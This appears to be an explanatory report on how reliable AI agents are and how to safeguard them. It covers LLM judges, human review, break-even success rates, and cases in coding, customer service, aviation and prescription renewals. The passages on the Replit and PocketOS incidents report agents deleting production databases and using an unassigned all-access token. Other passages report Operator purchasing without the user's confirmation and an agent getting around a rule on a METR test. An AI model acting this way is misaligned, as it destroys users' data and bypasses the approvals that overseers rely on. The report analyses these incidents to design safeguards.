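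When no test exists, developers often ask another model to judge the work. Li and Hai tested models in this role on a set of items, many with planted errors. Some judges approved nearly everything or rejected nearly everything, which makes them useless as checks. Li and Hai's example of a more useful judge approves 80% of good work and 25% of bad work. The table shows what three such judges would do if their errors were independent.

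| Rule for accepting work | Good work accepted | Bad work accepted |
|---|---|---|
| One judge decides | 80% | 25% |
| At least one of three approves | 99.2% | 57.8% |
| At least two of three approve | 89.6% | 15.6% |
| All three approve | 51.2% | 1.6% |

Requiring all three judges to approve cuts the amount of bad work accepted more than tenfold, but it also rejects nearly half of the good work. The protection is weaker when the judges make the same mistakes. If they tend to agree more on bad work than on good work, unanimously approved work can even be less likely to be good than work approved by a split vote.

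Li and Hai chose the voting rule for each group of judges according to how serious each kind of mistake was, and tested it on items they had not used to set it. With mistakes weighted by seriousness, the average error was 15.7% lower than under majority voting. Most of the gain came from taking seriousness into account, and less than a fifth from allowing for errors the judges shared. A better voting rule alone is therefore far from enough to make up the shortfall.

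An agent's confidence can also determine which cases go to a person. GPT-5.5 succeeded on 71% of the Princeton tasks and had a discrimination score of 0.74. If its confidence ratings followed two overlapping bell curves, one for successes and one for failures, reviewing the fifth of tasks with the lowest ratings would catch only about 40% of the failures. If the reviewers fixed all of those, the success rate would rise to 82%, a gain of 0.2 nines.

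Agents often have information that would reveal a mistake but don't use it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examines 95 failed runs by multi-agent systems. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the mistake before the run failed, but in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. An agent or tool noticed a problem in 31% of the runs, but the response never corrected it.

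The study included only failed runs, so it doesn't show how often these systems caught a mistake and went on to succeed. The researchers also used an AI model to label the records, although they compared its labels with human ones. Their results suggest that a separate judge could catch many errors by reading evidence the agents had ignored, but they did not test one.

In the typical run, the original mistake came about a fifth of the way through, long before any visible sign of failure. Mittal also found that agents rarely recovered after their first error, and recommends checking each step that is easy to check. This should stop an error from spreading, but unlike a final check on the whole result, it requires a way to recognise a correct step.

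### What human reviewers can catch

A person can judge work that has no automatic test, but reviewers miss errors too. HSE usually assumes that an operator fails to respond correctly one time in ten, or one time in a hundred in exceptional cases. At those rates, human review would add one or two nines. But these figures are for operators responding to alarms, and a reviewer reading an agent's work usually has no warning that something is wrong. In the hospital simulation, only 55% of the pairs of staff noticed the patient's opioid allergy, and a safeguard that catches 55% of failures adds about 0.35 nines.

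The reviewer's job also becomes harder as the agent improves. A reviewer who checks 200 cases a day would see ten failures a day if the agent succeeded 95% of the time, one a week at 99.9%, and one every two years at 99.999%. Psychologists who study visual search have found that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, a known problem in airport baggage screening.

If the same thing happens to people who review agents, it will offset part of each improvement in the agent. Suppose an agent fails 5% of its tasks and a reviewer catches 90% of the failures, so 0.5% of the tasks go wrong. If the agent's failure rate falls to 1% but the reviewer now catches only half of the failures, 0.5% of the tasks still go wrong.

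Airport security managers insert images of weapons into X-ray scans to keep screeners alert and measure how many weapons they miss. A company could similarly plant errors in the work its reviewers check. By the rule of three, a reviewer who catches all of 30 planted errors probably misses fewer than 10% of errors like them. Planting errors is much quicker than waiting for 30 real failures from an agent that seldom fails. But planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones, and a reviewer who relies on the same wrong customer record as the agent will approve the wrong refund.

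Whether review is worthwhile depends on how long it takes compared with doing the work. Suppose a task takes a person 30 minutes, and an agent does it correctly 95% of the time. If a reviewer checks each result in five minutes and redoes the failures, the average task takes 6.5 minutes of human time, a saving of 78%. If checking takes 20 minutes, because the reviewer has to repeat much of the research, the saving falls to 28%. A company that handles 1,000 such tasks a day would need about ten full-time reviewers to check them at five minutes each, and more than 40 at 20 minutes each.

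Mistakes in work that looks finished can be the hardest to find, so a quick review can miss them. A reviewer who only checks that a report reads well will catch spelling mistakes but miss an invented figure. Checking every figure against its source will catch it, but takes nearly as much work as writing the report.

### When these measures add a nine

Two safeguards that each catch 90% of failures would raise an agent's success rate from 95% to 99.95% if their misses were independent. If the first is an automatic check and the second is a human reviewer who catches only half of what the check misses, because those failures are subtle, the rate rises only to 99.75%. The reviewer then adds 0.3 nines of reliability instead of one.

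The agent's own failure rate still matters. With the same two safeguards, an agent that fails 20% of its tasks would leave 0.2% wrong, compared with 0.05% for one that fails 5%. People would also have four times as many failed tasks to finish, which might cost more than the agent saves.

Voting can add a nine of reliability, cutting failures tenfold, if no more than about a tenth of errors have a common cause and the system can compare answers exactly. A check can also add a nine if it catches at least 90% of failures and takes much less effort than the work itself. Reading invoices can meet these conditions, because the items must add up to the total and a second reading takes little effort. Deciding whether a customer deserves an exception to the refund policy usually doesn't meet them, because several models may misread the policy in the same way and nobody can check the answer without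 making the decision again.

A safeguard also has to act before the damage is done, unless someone can reverse it. Wang and colleagues describe an agent that had to get information from a colleague named Alex Turner through a company's chat system. It renamed the account it was using to "Alex Turner", sent its question to someone else, and waited for 81 turns. Restarting the agent would not have changed the account's name back.

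Returning the agent to its state just before the mistake would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 failed runs. More often, the fault was in a plan or rule that the agent would have followed again. Restoring an agent can also do new damage, because the agent may repeat an action it had already completed, such as a payment.

Companies can make more of an agent's actions reversible by changing the process around it. They can hold a refund for a day so that a reviewer has time to stop it, or hold a draft email until someone approves it. These delays lose some of the speed that makes agents attractive, but voting and checking cannot recall a payment that has already left the account.

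## Which uses of agents are premature

Safeguards take time and money, and some jobs don't need them. An agent that sorts newsletters into folders can make many mistakes without doing much harm, unlike one that moves money. How reliable an agent must be before it works unsupervised depends on how much harm a failure would do compared with the benefit of a success.

### The break-even success rate

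Suppose a company gains V dollars each time its agent succeeds and loses L dollars each time it fails. If the success rate is p, the average result per task is pV − (1 − p)L. This is positive when

p > L / (V + L)

The highest failure rate the company can afford is V/(V + L), so the number of nines it needs is

log₁₀(1 + L/V)

If a success is worth $10, the agent breaks even at a success rate of 50% when a failure costs $10, 99% when it costs $1,000 and 99.999% when it costs $1 million. Once failures cost much more than successes are worth, each tenfold increase in the cost of a failure adds about one nine to the break-even success rate.

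The formula also gives the cost of failure that would justify a given reliability requirement. A requirement of 99.9% makes sense if a failure costs about 1,000 times what a success is worth, and 99.999% if it costs about 100,000 times. Rabanser and colleagues did not derive their call for three to five nines this way, but for a task worth $10, it corresponds to losses of $10,000 to $1 million per failure.

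L is an average over all failures, and a few expensive ones can account for most of it. If 99 failures in 100 cost $10 each and the other costs $100,000, the average is about $1,010 and the agent needs a 99% success rate. If only one failure in 1,000 were that expensive, 92% would be enough. A company therefore needs to know what share of its agent's failures are expensive.

If a person would otherwise do the work, the company should count only the mistakes the agent makes beyond those the person would make. Suppose a person makes a $1,000 mistake on 1% of tasks and the agent saves $10 of labour per task. The agent could make that mistake on up to 2% of tasks before the extra mistakes cost more than the labour it saves.

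### Adding a reviewer

Now suppose a person reviews every result at a cost of R and catches a share d of the failures, which then do no harm. The average result per task is pV − (1 − p)(1 − d)L − R, so the agent breaks even when

p = (R + (1 − d)L) / (V + (1 − d)L)

The review is worthwhile if the average loss it prevents, d(1 − p)L, exceeds its cost, R. The table assumes that a success is worth $10 and that a review costs $2 and catches 90% of failures.

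| Cost of a failure | Break-even rate, unsupervised | Break-even rate, with review | Rate above which review costs more than it saves |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 50% | 27% | 78% |
| $1,000 | 99.0% | 92.7% | 99.8% |
| $1 million | 99.999% | 99.992% | 99.9998% |

Checking an agent's work can still be worthwhile after the agent passes the unsupervised break-even rate. When a failure costs $1,000, an agent that succeeds 99.5% of the time would earn an average of $4.95 per task unsupervised and $7.45 with a reviewer. When a failure costs $1 million, review lowers the required success rate by less than one nine, because the failures the reviewer misses are still very expensive. Reviewers may also catch a smaller share of failures as failures become rarer, which would make the figures in the last column too high.

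### When average cost is the wrong test

The formula applies only if later gains can make up for a loss. Suppose an agent earns $10 per task and causes a $1 million loss once in 200,000 tasks. It makes an average profit of $5 per task, but a company with no reserves would need 100,000 tasks to earn $1 million and would have a 39% chance of suffering the loss first. A large company could absorb the loss.

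Some losses, such as a patient's death or the permanent destruction of records, can't be made up by any number of successful tasks, even though a company can put a price on them.

The formula also sets the required success rate too low when other people bear the cost of failures. If an agent wrongly refuses a $300 refund, the company may lose only $10 in handling the complaint. On a task worth $10, the company would break even at a 50% success rate, but counting the customer's loss raises the requirement to 97%. Legal liability can correct this by shifting part of the customer's loss to the company, as when Air Canada had to pay for its chatbot's wrong answer.

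### Assisting a person and acting unsupervised

Rabanser and colleagues distinguish augmentation, in which a person reviews and approves an agent's output before it takes effect, from automation, in which the output is the final action. In their example, an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but is unacceptable as an autonomous system.

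When a person catches every mistake, a failure wastes only the time spent on review. The agent then saves time on average if its success rate is higher than the review time divided by the time a person would need to do the task. If a task takes an hour and reviewing an attempt takes ten minutes, the agent has to succeed more than 17% of the time. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. At that rate, an agent would save time on a three-hour task if the review took less than about 80 minutes.

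Rabanser and colleagues think human review explains why coding assistants spread despite imperfect reliability. Before AI arrived, programmers could already run automated tests, compare the old and new versions line by line, and undo a change that turned out to be wrong. The reviewer is also often the person who asked for the code, so they know what it should do.

Human review helps less if the reviewer misses mistakes or gets tired of looking for them. Rabanser and colleagues note that researchers have barely measured how well people and agents work together on tasks with many steps, so it isn't clear how much lower the standard for an assistant can be.

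An assistant can also act unsupervised without its user choosing to allow it. OpenAI's Operator, for example, made a purchase without its user's confirmation. An approval step protects the user only if the agent can't bypass it, as when a bank releases a payment only after the customer approves it on their phone.

### Coding with review and tests

Coding agents are already useful when a programmer reviews their work, tests cover the important behaviour and the team can reverse a bad change. Devstral-2 solves 63.5% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, far above the break-even rate for an assistant whose work is quick to check. Even unsupervised use may be worthwhile for throwaway code, such as a prototype nobody depends on, because a failure means little more than having to try again.

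If a change to a live service saves $100 of an engineer's time and a bad one causes a $1 million outage, the agent needs a success rate of 99.99% to break even. No published coding result is close to that, although most failed changes would not cause an outage.

Amazon's outages show how hard it can be to establish an agent's part in a failure. In March 2026, its retail business called engineers to a meeting about a series of incidents. Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026) reports that a briefing note listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. The Financial Times had also linked Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, to a 13-hour outage at its cloud business the previous December, according to Tech Brew (2026). The outage came after the agent deleted and recreated part of its environment.

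Amazon disputes much of this. It told Fortune (2026) that only one of the incidents discussed at the meeting was related to AI, that none involved AI-written code, and that junior engineers did not need a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes. A week later, Fortune (2026) cited a CNBC report that someone had deleted the reference to AI from the document before the meeting. Amazon blamed a user error and said its systems had let the error have a wider effect than it should have.

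On either account, one change could do too much damage, but a company can limit that damage by releasing each change to 1% of its customers first. If this cuts the cost of a bad change from $1 million to $10,000, the agent in the example needs a success rate of 99% instead of 99.99%. Unsupervised changes would become reasonable for services where such limits work and where bad changes are rare enough in the company's own records. Unsupervised changes that take effect everywhere at once would remain premature.

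### Customer service with refunds

On the Princeton airline tasks, GPT-5.2 completed about 60% of cases and broke at least one rule in 5% of attempts. If each completed case saved a company $5 and a person took over the harmless failures at no extra cost, the agent would save an average of $3 per attempt before the cost of rule violations. It would break even if the average violation cost $60.

A $50 cap on refunds would keep most wrong refunds below that level. But a wrongly cancelled flight could cost several hundred dollars, and if the average violation cost $300, the agent would have to break rules in no more than 1% of attempts. The estimate also assumes that harmless failures reach a person, which is optimistic because most agents in that study judged their own work poorly. Newer models may break fewer rules than GPT-5.2 did.

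Inconsistent decisions are a separate problem. Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) describes an airline agent that approves the same refund request in only three of five attempts. Customers with the same claim would get different results, which could expose the airline to legal action. The response also mentions New York City's chatbot, which gave different and incorrect answers to ten journalists who asked the same question.

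Small mistakes can also be too expensive if each success is worth very little. McDonald's began testing automated order-taking at its drive-throughs with IBM in 2021. Customers shared stories of bacon-topped ice cream and orders for hundreds of chicken nuggets, according to ICAEW, a professional body for accountants. McDonald's ended the trial after three years, citing a "thoughtful review". The mistakes are a likely reason, but not a confirmed one. If automation saves 50 cents on each correct order and a wrong order costs $5 to fix, the system must get about 91% of orders right to break even.

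Agents can reasonably answer routine questions and issue small refunds that the company can reverse. Letting agents issue large refunds or cancel bookings without a check is premature. A company could justify it by reviewing several hundred of its own cases, including those the agent marked as successful, and finding that policy violations are rare enough given the harm they cause. It would also need to give customers an easy way to reach a person.

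### Write access to production databases

In 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a production database, the live records a business runs on, despite instructions not to. This suggests that instructions can't be the only protection.

A similar case in April 2026 involved PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's database and backups with a single request, causing a 30-hour outage. According to Information Age, founder Jeremy Crane said the latest backup he could recover was three months old. Bookings and new customer accounts from those three months seemed to be lost.

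According to Railway, which hosted the database, the agent was working on an unrelated task when it decided that deleting the storage would help (Abdelwahab, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*). It found an access token on the user's computer and sent the deletion request directly to Railway's servers. The token gave it access to everything in the account, although Railway also offered tokens limited to one project.

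When a user deleted storage through Railway's website, Railway kept it for 48 hours in case they changed their mind. The agent used a different route that deleted the storage immediately and made the backups look unavailable too. Railway later recovered all the data and now applies the 48-hour delay to both routes.

A delay that allows deletions to be undone can help more than a much better agent. Suppose an agent saves $50 on each database task and losing the database costs $1 million. To break even, the agent could destroy the database in at most one of every 20,000 tasks, which is 4.3 nines of reliability, and testers would need about 60,000 tasks without such a failure to show it. If deletions can be undone and each mistake costs only $5,000 in lost working time, two nines are enough, and about 300 tasks without a failure could show it.

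Later cases also show how much the loss depends on backups. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* describes a Claude agent that deleted a year of lecture notes, which their owner recovered from Dropbox. TechRadar's *'I broke something'*, which relies on a single Reddit post, describes an agent that was clearing out a test folder when it followed links to the real files and deleted about 48,000 of them. The user had no remote copy. Ten of the agent's 11 jobs had gone well, a success rate of 91%.

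Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage with no attacker involved. Cyera sells data security products, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. Nobody has counted the tasks that went well, so the 188 cases don't give a failure rate.

Giving an unsupervised agent the power to permanently delete live data is premature. It becomes much easier to justify if the agent can't reach the backups, has a token that covers only its own task, and needs a person to approve permanent deletions. These limits protect the data even if the next model makes a mistake that no test revealed.

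### Accidents, attacks and deliberate rule-breaking

None of these deletions involved an attacker. Princeton's response to the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation separates such failures from adversarial attacks and from backdoors, which are weaknesses someone planted on purpose.

An agent's success rate on ordinary tasks is a poor guide to its success rate under attack. If an agent wrongly approves one refund request in 1,000, a company with honest customers loses very little. But a fraudster who discovers the wording of that request can reuse it, and the agent could fail on nearly all of those requests. The break-even formula therefore applies only to failures that nobody is trying to cause.

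An agent may also get around a rule to finish its task, as GPT-5.6 Sol did on one of METR's tests. Unlike a slip, this may happen every time the rule is in the agent's way.

PocketOS is a borderline case. The agent used a token that nobody had given it for the task, but Railway describes the deletion as a misjudged attempt to fix a problem. Crane quoted a written "confession" in which the agent listed the safety rules it had broken. This is weak evidence of a motive, because a language model can write a plausible explanation of an action afterwards whether or not it is accurate. Limiting the agent's permissions would have helped whatever its motive.

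### Emergencies in the cockpit

The best model on AeroCopilotBench succeeded on 72.6% of attempts, but many failures across the 12 models were not dangerous in themselves. Yuan and colleagues found that two-thirds of the failed attempts met every critical goal and missed only less important ones. About a third missed a critical goal, and 1% completed the task but broke a safety rule.

In an emergency, an agent must achieve critical goals as well as avoid dangerous actions. Gemini 3.5 Flash broke a safety rule in 0.5% of its attempts, compared with 2.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but Gemini missed a critical goal in about 10%.

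Suppose an emergency that is fatal if mishandled happens once in 100,000 flight hours, and an agent handling it alone makes a fatal mistake 3% of the time. The agent would cause three fatal failures per ten million flight hours, 300 times the limit of one per billion for a catastrophic failure condition. A pilot who checked the agent's actions would catch some mistakes, but the benchmark didn't test models alongside real pilots.

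Unsupervised use in aircraft emergencies is premature. Researchers would first need to give the models the aircraft handbook and checklists, compare the models' performance with pilots' on the same emergencies, and show that dangerous failures are extremely rare. Even then, aviation rules prohibit any single failure from causing a catastrophe, so the aircraft would need some independent protection.

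### Prescription renewals in Utah

In the clinical audits of hospital records, the best system was right 76.1% of the time. A pilot in Utah provides evidence from real patients on a narrower task. Since January 2026, the state has allowed the health company Doctronic to use AI to renew existing prescriptions for chronic conditions such as diabetes and high blood pressure.

Doctronic still renews prescriptions under physician supervision. According to Healthesystems, physicians review the renewals for the first 250 patients before the prescriptions go to a pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, they review every decision afterwards.

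When Utah approved the pilot, Deseret News (2026) reported Doctronic's claim that its system matched physicians' treatment plans 99% of the time. Agreement was lower in the pilot's first five months. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and that physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. The sample was small, and the reviewing physicians work with Doctronic. Utah has started an independent review.

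On 20 April, Utah's Medical Licensing Board strongly recommended suspending the pilot (Hooper Lundy, *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program*, 2026). The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that a physician approves every renewal in the first phase. The American College of Physicians objects to later letting an AI approve renewals without a physician's review at the time, because a refill request may be a chance to notice a worsening condition or a drug complication.

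That objection matters for how the state measures success. If a patient doesn't mention a new symptom and the reviewing physician sees only what the AI saw, both may approve a harmful renewal, and the case would count as agreement. But some disagreements may be about minor matters that would not have hurt anyone.

### Thresholds set by institutions

Utah has set numerical thresholds in a similar scheme for another company, Legion Health. The Utah Department of Commerce requires a physician agreement rate above 98% on the first 250 requests, which physicians review in advance, and above 99% on the next 1,000, which they review afterwards. By the break-even formula, these thresholds suit a task where a failure does about 50 to 100 times as much harm as a success does good.

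The thresholds cover too few requests to establish high reliability. To pass the first stage, Legion's AI can have at most four disagreements in 250 requests. An AI with a true disagreement rate of 3% would have about a 13% chance of passing. Having at most nine disagreements in the next 1,000 requests would show, with 95% confidence, that the true rate was below about 1.6%. That rate corresponds to 1.8 nines of reliability, well short of the three to five that Rabanser and colleagues call for.

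Utah also limits what Legion's AI can do. It can't issue new prescriptions, change doses or prescribe controlled substances, and it must pass a case to a clinician if it detects signs such as suicidal thoughts or severe side effects. Doctronic's 91% would not meet either of Legion's thresholds. On the evidence so far, renewing prescriptions without a physician's approval is premature. Independent results above the thresholds, with a record of how serious the disagreements were, would make a good case for a trial of the most routine drugs.

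Insurers have used a different kind of threshold. Armilla's *Insurers launch cover for losses caused by AI chatbot errors* (2025) describes policies underwritten at Lloyd's of London that cover legal costs and damages when an AI tool underperforms. Tech Monitor reports that one mistake does not guarantee a payout, because the AI's performance must fall significantly below what the insurer and the customer initially expected. Armilla's chief executive gave the example of a chatbot whose accuracy drops from 95% to 85%. This threshold does not show how reliable an agent should be, because a chatbot that was 85% accurate from the start would not have deteriorated.

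Princeton's response recommends that companies set their own thresholds before moving an agent from testing to real use, and that the US standards agency NIST match reliability requirements to particular uses, as IEC 61508 does with its safety levels. It calls for a higher standard of consistency and safety for a chatbot that handles financial transactions than for an internal research assistant, but gives no figures for either.
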